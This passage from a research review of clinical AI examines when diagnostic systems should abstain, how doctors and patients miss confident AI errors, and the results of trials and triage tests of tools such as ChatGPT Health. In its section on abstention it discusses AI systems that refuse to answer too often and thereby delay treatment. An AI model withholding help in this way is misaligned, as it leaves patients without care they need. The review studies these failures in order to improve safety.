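In ordinary medical notes, however, doctors often leave out normal findings, so treating an unmentioned disease as absent can be reasonable. Watanabe and colleagues didn't test any doctors, because the scoring rules determine the right answer in every case. Doctors would probably make some of the same assumptions, especially if nobody told them that the notes listed every finding.

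### What abstaining costs

Watanabe and colleagues warn that too much abstention can delay treatment and lead to unnecessary tests. The example of 1,000 cases shows how quickly these harms can grow. The hospital refers two patients for every error it avoids when the system's confidence is below 60%, about three at 60–80%, ten at 80–95% and 50 above 95%.

Even these figures are correct only if doctors make no mistakes on the cases they receive. If doctors misjudged 15% of the 300 cases in which the system is 80–95% confident, referring those cases would produce 45 errors instead of the system's 30. The best cut-off for referral therefore depends on who takes over the cases and how soon.

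Abstention can also alarm patients. Someone who reads that a chatbot can't rule out cancer may spend weeks worrying or seek a scan that no doctor would recommend. Clinicians may also stop using a tool that often gives no answer. If a system answers half of 1,000 cases and half of the clinicians stop using it, only about 250 patients can benefit from its answers.

Asking for a specific fact is often much less disruptive than refusing to answer. In the CHADS₂ example, asking whether the patient has diabetes could settle the matter in seconds. A test that allows only "I abstain" as an alternative to answering can't distinguish such a question from an unhelpful refusal. Developers could give more credit for identifying the fact that would change the decision than for declining to answer.

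### Whether abstention has improved medical results

The evidence comes from written questions, not patients' outcomes. Letting models abstain had mixed effects in MedAbstain, while warning them about errors did more good than harm in ClinDet-Bench. Evidence about penalties during training is less direct. Damani and colleagues rewarded models for well-calibrated confidence, which worked on general questions. After additional training, vision-language models declined most requests with missing or mismatched images. Neither result shows that penalizing errors would make a clinical system's advice safer.

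The experiment proposed earlier, with copies of one model trained on different rewards, could test this if each copy also reported its confidence. Researchers would compare how many severe errors the accuracy-trained and penalised copies made when answering the same share of cases, such as the 80% in which each was most confident. If the penalised copy made fewer, the penalty would have improved its answers or its ability to identify its own likely errors. If both made the same number, any reduction in errors in normal use would come from answering fewer cases, which a hospital could achieve with the accuracy-trained copy by raising the confidence required to answer. The cases should include decidable and undecidable versions of the same patient's record, and enough patients with rare diseases to analyse them separately.

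A trial would then have to measure the effect on care. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to a system that always answers or to one that can ask for information and refer patients. They would follow all patients, including those the system referred, and count severe errors by both the system and the doctors. They would also record delays, extra tests and how often clinicians used the system. If severe errors affected about 1% of patients, the trial would need at least the 4,700 patients per group given earlier to detect a halving of that rate. This is a minimum because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results.

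## Do clinicians and patients catch confident errors?

The person reading a system's confident wrong answer has the last chance to prevent harm. In experiments, doctors caught many wrong suggestions but accepted enough of them to lower their accuracy, even after training. Members of the public did only slightly better than chance at picking out a chatbot's correct suggestions.

The catch rate is the share of errors that people notice before acting on them. A system that makes fewer serious errors can still harm more patients if its errors are harder to catch, as in the image reconstruction example.

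### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included practice in judging the models' answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o and conventional references.

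Half of the physicians received the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from marked the answers. The protocol's reasoning score gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the next steps.

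| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong suggestion. If the six cases were equally hard and the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases. With sound advice, they would have correctly diagnosed nearly three more patients in ten. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, so some errors did no harm only because the physician never looked at them.

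The comparison group received sound advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which it was worse, lowering their accuracy below their own baseline. GPT-4o's age matters less here than in most studies, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors might find each one just as convincing.

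### How often the advice is wrong

AI advice has also improved diagnosis. In an earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. However, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found almost no benefit among 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without. Training in language models may explain why the Pakistani physicians gained more, but those without the model also scored much lower than in the other study, which left more room to improve.

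In both trials, the model alone outscored the physicians who could consult it. The physicians must sometimes have ignored good advice, so clinicians who review a model's answers can reject correct ones as well as miss errors.

The net effect depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose sound advice raises accuracy by *g* points, wrong advice lowers it by *l* points, and a share *q* of the advice is wrong. Average accuracy then changes by

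(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *l*

The change is zero when *q* = *g*/(*g* + *l*). An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which McKnight's Senior Living summarises, provides similar figures. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, and predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The standard model also made mistakes, so these figures aren't quite the effects of right and wrong advice. But they can show what would happen if a tool worked normally for most patients and was biased for a hidden subgroup.

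| Share of patients in the subgroup | Change in clinicians' average accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 1% | +2.8 |
| 10% | +1.5 |
| 20% | +0.1 |
| 30% | −1.4 |
| 50% | −4.2 |

If the subgroup made up 1% of a hospital's patients, average accuracy would rise by almost three points, but accuracy for patients in the subgroup would fall by more than 11. Clinicians' review would not protect those patients.

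The calculation assumes that people check advice equally carefully no matter how often it is wrong. They may check less carefully when errors are rare, since a doctor who has seen 200 good suggestions in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Physicians in an experiment may also be more alert than they would be at the end of a long shift.

### Experience and independent judgement

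Even specialists with years of experience reading a type of image follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
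|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists lost 37 points and the least experienced lost 60. The study used no real AI product, so it measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice. That advice was wrong 30% of the time, and few hospitals would keep a tool with that error rate. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that the medical students with the weakest initial accuracy gained most from AI. However, the students didn't seem able to tell reliably when it had helped or misled them.

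A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. In some consultations, chosen at random, the doctors could see suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-4o. One of the doctor's three diagnoses was right in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it.

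In one study of an AI assistant made by Medsys AI, when the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. More than two thirds of these matching errors would probably have happened without the assistant, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. The unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up, which may have made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a clinic. At least one of the researchers works for Medsys AI.

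The 38.8% figure matters for atypical patients because an illness that looks like something else can mislead a doctor and a model in the same way. The doctor's review is therefore not an independent check, and neither is a second opinion from a hospital that uses the same model.

Errors are easier to catch when the doctor can see the evidence. According to *Black Box Warning*, when software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation from heart tracings, clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong readings, and 10% of the wrong readings led to unnecessary drugs. Clinicians caught a larger share of errors than in the mammogram study, perhaps partly because they can check a tracing in seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A long explanation of a rare disease is much harder to verify than a heart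 tracing.

### Visit notes and drafted messages

Many doctors now review AI-written text. Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note, and other tools draft replies to patients' messages. AHRQ cites research in which scribes introduced errors into 70% of notes. It also cites a hallucination rate of 6% for drafted replies and a finding that 7.1% of these replies posed a severe risk of harm.

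The 70% figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because a long note has many places for a mistake. If a note contains 40 statements and each has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, about 70% of notes will contain at least one error. AHRQ doesn't say how serious the errors were or how many notes the researchers examined. The 6% and 7.1% come from separate studies, so the severe drafts aren't a subset of those with hallucinations. A reply can also be dangerous without containing a hallucination, such as one advising someone with signs of a stroke to rest.

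Doctors can correct each draft before the patient receives it. If 71 of 1,000 drafts are dangerous and doctors catch 90% of those, about seven dangerous messages still go out.

Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements. Suppose a patient comes in about her knee and mentions on her way out that her chest feels tight when she climbs stairs. If an AI scribe invents a penicillin allergy, the note contains a line the doctor can question. If it leaves out the chest tightness, the note looks like a complete record of a knee visit. The doctor would have to remember the remark or replay the recording, which could take longer than writing the note. A colleague who reads the note a month later has no memory of the visit to compare it with.

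Omissions also made up most of the severe errors in the treatment plans that Wu and colleagues tested. Software could reduce omissions in notes by listing, for the doctor to check, every symptom in the recording that the draft leaves out. But if one model writes both the draft and the list, both may leave out the same symptom.

### What people tell a chatbot and what they take from it

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), studied 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten scenarios, then named possible conditions and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group relied on whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

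| | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Model's suggestions during the conversation | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% |

About 26 points were lost before the model suggested a relevant condition, and at least 34 more between its suggestion and the participant's answer.

The first loss came partly from people giving the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began this way, though in seven of those the participant later added more symptoms. The models' answers also contributed. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

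The second loss came from how people used the models' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people filtered out few of the wrong suggestions. Two participants seemed to judge the chatbot as they would a person, for instance by how confident it sounded.

The models' own errors mattered more in decisions about urgency. Alone, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, and participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. Most of the wrong decisions would therefore have occurred even if participants had given the models every detail and followed their advice exactly.

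The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and judged urgency about as well. The participants weren't ill, though, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or read the answer more carefully. The scenarios involved common conditions, so the results may differ for rare diseases. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but developers would need to test them with real people to find out. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model acting as the patient, it found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results for each scenario had no clear relationship to those of real people.

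Confident errors may be poorly filtered because lay people are more likely to adopt an AI explanation as their own view, whereas physicians tend to use it to check their own thinking, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Doctors later correct some of these beliefs, but only for patients who make an appointment. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, has warned that family doctors increasingly have to begin consultations by undoing wrong information from AI, Pulse reports.

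### Urgency advice from ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The underlying system was gpt-5-mini, a small GPT-5 model, according to the study log. The researchers sent it 960 requests based on 30 scenarios and asked how urgently the patient needed care. They reported that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, and news coverage repeated the figure.

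That percentage comes from only two scenarios, which the researchers repeated while varying details such as the patient's race and sex. They added four better-known emergencies in a supplementary test.

| Emergency | Responses with too little urgency |
|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

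Across all six, the rate was 17%. The researchers chose the scenarios, so neither percentage estimates how often the system would mishandle real emergencies. In the test, however, it repeatedly failed on one dangerous case. In the asthma scenario, its response identified a warning sign in the blood results but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

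Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the model every detail in one message, so these errors came from the model, not from details a patient left out. They also told it to give its recommendation as a single letter and not to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that this exam-like format affects the results, but its experiments don't support the simple claim that natural conversation fixes the problem. No patients took part in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, so it can't show how many would have ignored the advice and gone to hospital anyway.

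Newer models did better in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used a different set of questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in four, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11.

A user who asks how sure the chatbot is may get no useful warning. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 responses that underrated a psychiatric emergency, all given with high confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of all rated responses, so there was about a 36% chance that all 23 would have high confidence even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy.

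### Warnings and second looks

Warnings can be unreliable too. ChatGPT Health sometimes displays a banner with a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' tests, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses to people with suicidal thoughts. One scenario described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared all 16 times when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but never when the researchers added normal blood test results, which don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

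Doctors did better when warned about specific cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each case. The rating was averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

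The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. It probably also overstates how well the light would detect errors that a model makes on its own. The researchers inserted the errors into one model's advice, so the three models rating that advice weren't especially likely to make the same ones. But on RadSaFE-200, models often chose the same wrong option. If all three rating models made the same error as the advising model, the light could be green, and the doctor might trust the wrong advice more than they would without a light.

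Explanations have helped less. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with the biased model's predictions alone and 63.9% when explanations were added, a difference that could be due to chance. Time pressure would probably make such errors worse in practice, according to an accompanying editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

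A hospital could also hide the AI's advice until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. But recording a diagnosis first takes extra time, and a doctor who has committed to a wrong answer may be slow to accept a correction. Making doctors acknowledge a warning may achieve little alone. Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge red alerts, but treatment errors hardly fell until managers began coaching them.

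Doctors may not learn from outcomes alone. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which doctors failed to notice that a treatment was ineffective, even though patients healed just as often without it. The doctors were no better than lay people at identifying the AI's errors.

### Measuring the catch rate

To find out whether review is a dependable safeguard, researchers would have to study natural errors at their usual frequency, over months of ordinary work. They could randomly assign doctors to work without AI, with AI, or with AI that shows its advice only after the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. A panel that didn't know what each doctor had decided would later identify the wrong advice. The researchers would then report the share of wrong advice and the share of right advice that doctors rejected. They would need both figures because a doctor who rejected all advice would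 catch every error but gain nothing from the system.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, the trial would need about 93 errors in each group that used AI. If 1% of the advice is seriously wrong, each of these groups would need about 9,300 consultations, plus extra because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. The researchers should compare the first month with the sixth, to see whether doctors check less as they come to trust the system. They should also analyse rare diseases separately, since a doctor who has never seen a disease may have no reason to question the advice.

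A trial with patients would need to record each stage of the conversation. Nurses could interview people with new symptoms, then let them consult either a chatbot or their usual sources. Researchers would give the nurse's full account to the same chatbot and compare its advice with the advice it gave the patient and with what the patient did. This would separate the model's own errors from those caused by missing information and from cases where the patient didn't follow good advice. Nurses would have to step in whenever someone with an emergency decided to stay at home, and researchers would count each such decision as an error the patient had failed to catch.
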